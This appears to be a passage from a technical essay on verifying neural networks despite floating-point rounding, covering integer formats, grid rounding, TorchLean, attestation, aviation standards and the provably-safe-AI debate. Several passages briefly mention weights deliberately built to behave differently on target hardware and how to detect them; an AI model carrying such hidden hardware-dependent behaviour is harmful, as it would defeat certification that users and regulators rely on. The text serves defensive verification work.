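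Special integer hardware is not always necessary, because float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. The absolute values of 784 products of 8-bit integers add up to at most 784 × 128 × 128, or about 12.8 million, which is below 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). A kernel that multiplies and adds these integers in float32 therefore makes no rounding errors, whatever order it adds the products in. For a neuron that takes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input, the sum could reach about 50 million, so the developer would need 7-bit integers to get the same guarantee.

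Binarized networks take the idea furthest by restricting weights and activations to −1 and 1. Each product is 1 if the two numbers are equal and −1 if they differ, so a sum of n products is twice the number of matching pairs, minus n. A neuron therefore only has to count the matching pairs and compare the count with a threshold. Jia and Rinard describe verification of these networks as sound and complete. Cordeiro and colleagues note that for some binarized designs, checking robustness becomes a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether a logical formula is true for some choice of true or false for each variable.

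These formats reduce accuracy if the developer uses too few bits, and verifying the resulting staircase functions can be slow, as the results on quantized networks showed. But with these formats the output does not depend on summation order, so the developer does not have to control it.

### Rounding to a coarse grid

Jia and Rinard propose a way to tolerate different floating-point kernels without making each one exact. The developer restricts all activations to multiples of a step s₀ and all weights to multiples of s₁. Every exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If E is a limit on the error of any kernel the system might use, and

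s₀s₁ > 2E,

the computed sum is always closer to the correct multiple than to any other. Rounding it to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

For example, suppose both steps are 1/16 and no kernel is off by more than 0.001. Exact sums are then multiples of 1/256, or about 0.0039, provided that any bias is too. If one kernel returns 1.4996 and another returns 1.5007, both results round to 384/256, which is exactly 1.5.

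Ordinary sums in float32 would rarely need this correction, since float32 can hold every multiple of 1/256 up to 65,536 exactly. The correction is more useful for Winograd's method, whose intermediate values can fall between grid points, and for 16-bit accumulators. E can be very loose, so the developer does not need to know the kernel's order of addition.

The next layer's inputs must also be multiples of 1/16, so the program must round a second time, to the coarser grid. All machines start this rounding from the same number and get the same result, but the verifier must also model it. Jia and Rinard suggested the method in a discussion and reported no experiments with it.

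The condition can also be used to detect suspicious weights. In the sum of 512 ones, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, the error can reach 512 and the worst-case bound is just over 1,000. Satisfying the condition with that bound would require a step of more than 2,000, but the weights of 1 allow a step of at most 1, so a developer who checked the condition would reject this network.

### One definition for the proof and the program

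All these methods require a precise description of the program. George and colleagues built TorchLean to provide one inside Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. The developer defines the network once, and TorchLean translates it into a graph of basic operations. Lean can then evaluate the same graph with real numbers to prove theorems, with intervals to compute bounds, or with float32 numbers to run the network.

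TorchLean has two models of float32. The first reproduces the format bit by bit, including infinities, undefined results and numbers close to zero, and can run programs. The second describes each operation as an exact calculation followed by rounding, which makes error bounds easier to prove. George and colleagues proved that the two agree for basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or is undefined, so an error bound proved with the second model also applies to the first.

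TorchLean's bit-level float32 model is slow to run. In one test, George and colleagues searched for inputs that violate a neural controller's requirements. The search took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python code and 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long. The model can serve as a reference for checking a faster program, but could hardly replace one.

To run fast, TorchLean calls GPU kernels written outside Lean. Each kernel corresponds to an operation defined in Lean, and the developer must assume that the two agree under stated conditions, including the rounding mode and the order of addition. George and colleagues record this agreement as an assumption wherever they have tested it but not proved it. They also treat the behavior of Lean's own fast float32 type as an assumption, because Lean's proof checker cannot analyze it.

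The same limitation affects some of TorchLean's verification results. Of 30 MNIST properties, bounds computed in Lean proved up to 6, while an outside verifier reported proving 13. TorchLean accepts outside results only after a Lean program has replayed them. But for these properties the replay used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, so even the checked results rely on arithmetic that Lean has not verified.

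A proof about a float32 program therefore still depends on the compiler that translates it, the libraries it calls, the driver that sends work to the GPU, and the chip. Developers can remove some of these dependencies. CompCert, for instance, is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code specifies. But CompCert does not produce GPU code, and no compiler can correct a faulty chip. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions because entries were missing from an internal table.

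File formats may also improve. Cordeiro and colleagues report that an ONNX working group has begun to define a version of the format for safety-related systems.

### Checking what is running

A user also needs to know that the network running is the approved one. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The user can compare the fingerprint of the installed weights with the one in the certificate.

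If a compiler folds normalization into the weights or quantizes them when the program starts, checking the original file's fingerprint does not confirm which numbers the processor uses. The certificate should therefore contain the fingerprint of the final compiled package, including its weights.

Remote attestation extends this check to a machine the user cannot inspect. As the machine starts, a security chip records fingerprints of the software and signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. The user verifies the signature and compares the record with a list of approved versions. This shows which software the machine loaded, but not everything the software does later. The P100 described earlier, for example, could use different convolution algorithms each time it started. For attestation to cover this, the developer would have to save the selected kernels in a configuration file,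 include that file in the fingerprint and prevent the program from selecting new ones.

A simpler test is to store some inputs with their exact expected outputs and run them whenever the system starts. If any bit differs, the execution environment has changed. The sums that reveal a kernel's order of addition work well here because a small change in grouping changes their result a lot. Ordinary images are less sensitive, and even if every test matches exactly, other inputs may not.

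### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation guidance calls for separate evidence for the trained model and the model on the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a W-shaped development process in reports written with the company Daedalean. The first half of the W covers training and ends with checks on the trained model. In the second half, the developer implements that model for the target system and verifies the result, called the inference model. EASA's guidance also has separate sections on implementing the trained model and verifying the inference model.

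None of this is a final rule yet. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and describes the contents as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for public comment. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed the November text as a proposal. The agency released the newest version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on June 3, 2026. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human present, and comments were open until August 12.

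The matching industry standard is also unfinished. The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their joint committee's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

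The first issue of the standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B. It also leaves out information security, which the committee is studying separately. An applicant could therefore follow the standard without addressing the risk that a supplier has designed the weights to behave differently on the target hardware.

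The draft standard's main objective for implementation is "semantics preservation", which means preserving the meaning of the trained model on the final hardware, according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023). *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition to support both the draft standard and EASA's concept paper. One option it describes is for the applicant to work out exactly what the training software does and then reproduce that behaviour identically in the new program.

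As with compiled programs, a certificate that is true only in real arithmetic does not hold for the deployed network, even if that network is an identical copy of the original. Semantics preservation is most useful when the applicant has verified the rounded program, because the proof then also applies to the software on the aircraft.

### The dispute over provable guarantees

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than a classifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification within that model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Advocates' examples include DNA synthesizers that provably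 cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such guarantees are unlikely in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not break. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. He expects formal verification to remain useful for code, but not to guarantee physical outcomes.

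Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. Checking every wire and transistor may be impossible in practice, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot see what the remote machine is running. Attestation partly answers this objection because it can identify the software on a remote machine, but the user must still trust the manufacturer of the security chip.

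False certificates caused by rounding do little to support Dickson's broader conclusion, or Fetzer's similar objection to program verification, because a verifier can bound rounding errors without a model of physics or biology. These certificates result from leaving out something the developer could have specified.

They are still a warning for the advocates, because the usual mathematical description of a neural network omits details that can reverse its output, even though a network is a digital object with every weight on file and is far easier to describe than a human body or a city. A proof about a deployed AI system in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues would have to include the number format and the order of addition, or an allowance that covers them, before addressing the harder question of what the system does in the world.

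### What a certificate should contain

Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers accounting for rounding should specify their requirements for the program that runs the network. A certificate that follows this advice would include the property, the input region, the parts of the system trusted without proof, and a description of the execution environment. The detail needed in that description depends on the method of proof. The table compares a float32 proof that covers every summation order, a float32 proof for one fixed order, and a proof for an 8-bit integer network.

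| Item | Float32, every order | Float32, one order | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fingerprint of the values that run | Fingerprint of the values that run | Fingerprint of the integers, biases and scale factors |
| Number format | Format of inputs, products and totals; rounding mode; treatment of numbers near zero | The same | Width of inputs and accumulator; rounding, clamping and overflow rules |
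| Operations | Standard multiplications and additions, with no Winograd or tensor-core kernels unless the proof allows for them | Every operation in sequence, including fused ones | Exact integer sums and the rescaling method |
| Summation order | Any | Exact grouping for every kernel and permitted batch size | Any, if totals cannot overflow |
| Compiler and libraries | Any that keep the weights, format and operations above | Exact versions, settings and chosen kernels | Any that keep the integer arithmetic above |
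| Hardware | Any that follows the IEEE standard for these operations | Chip model, number of cores and any partitioning | Any with correct integer arithmetic |

The certificate should also cover input processing. If the program divides pixel values by 255 before passing them to the network, the division rounds, and the proof must either include it or start from the rounded values. For networks that output probabilities, the certificate should specify how the program computes exponentials, since libraries compute them differently.

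The fixed-order certificate, in the middle column, is the hardest to maintain. A new driver, a larger batch or a move to a processor with more cores can invalidate it, even if the network's weights are unchanged. The owner would then have to show that the new kernels use the same order or run the verifier again. With the other two kinds of certificate, the owner can usually make these changes freely, but must check that the update doesn't introduce a different number format or a faster method that the proof does not cover.
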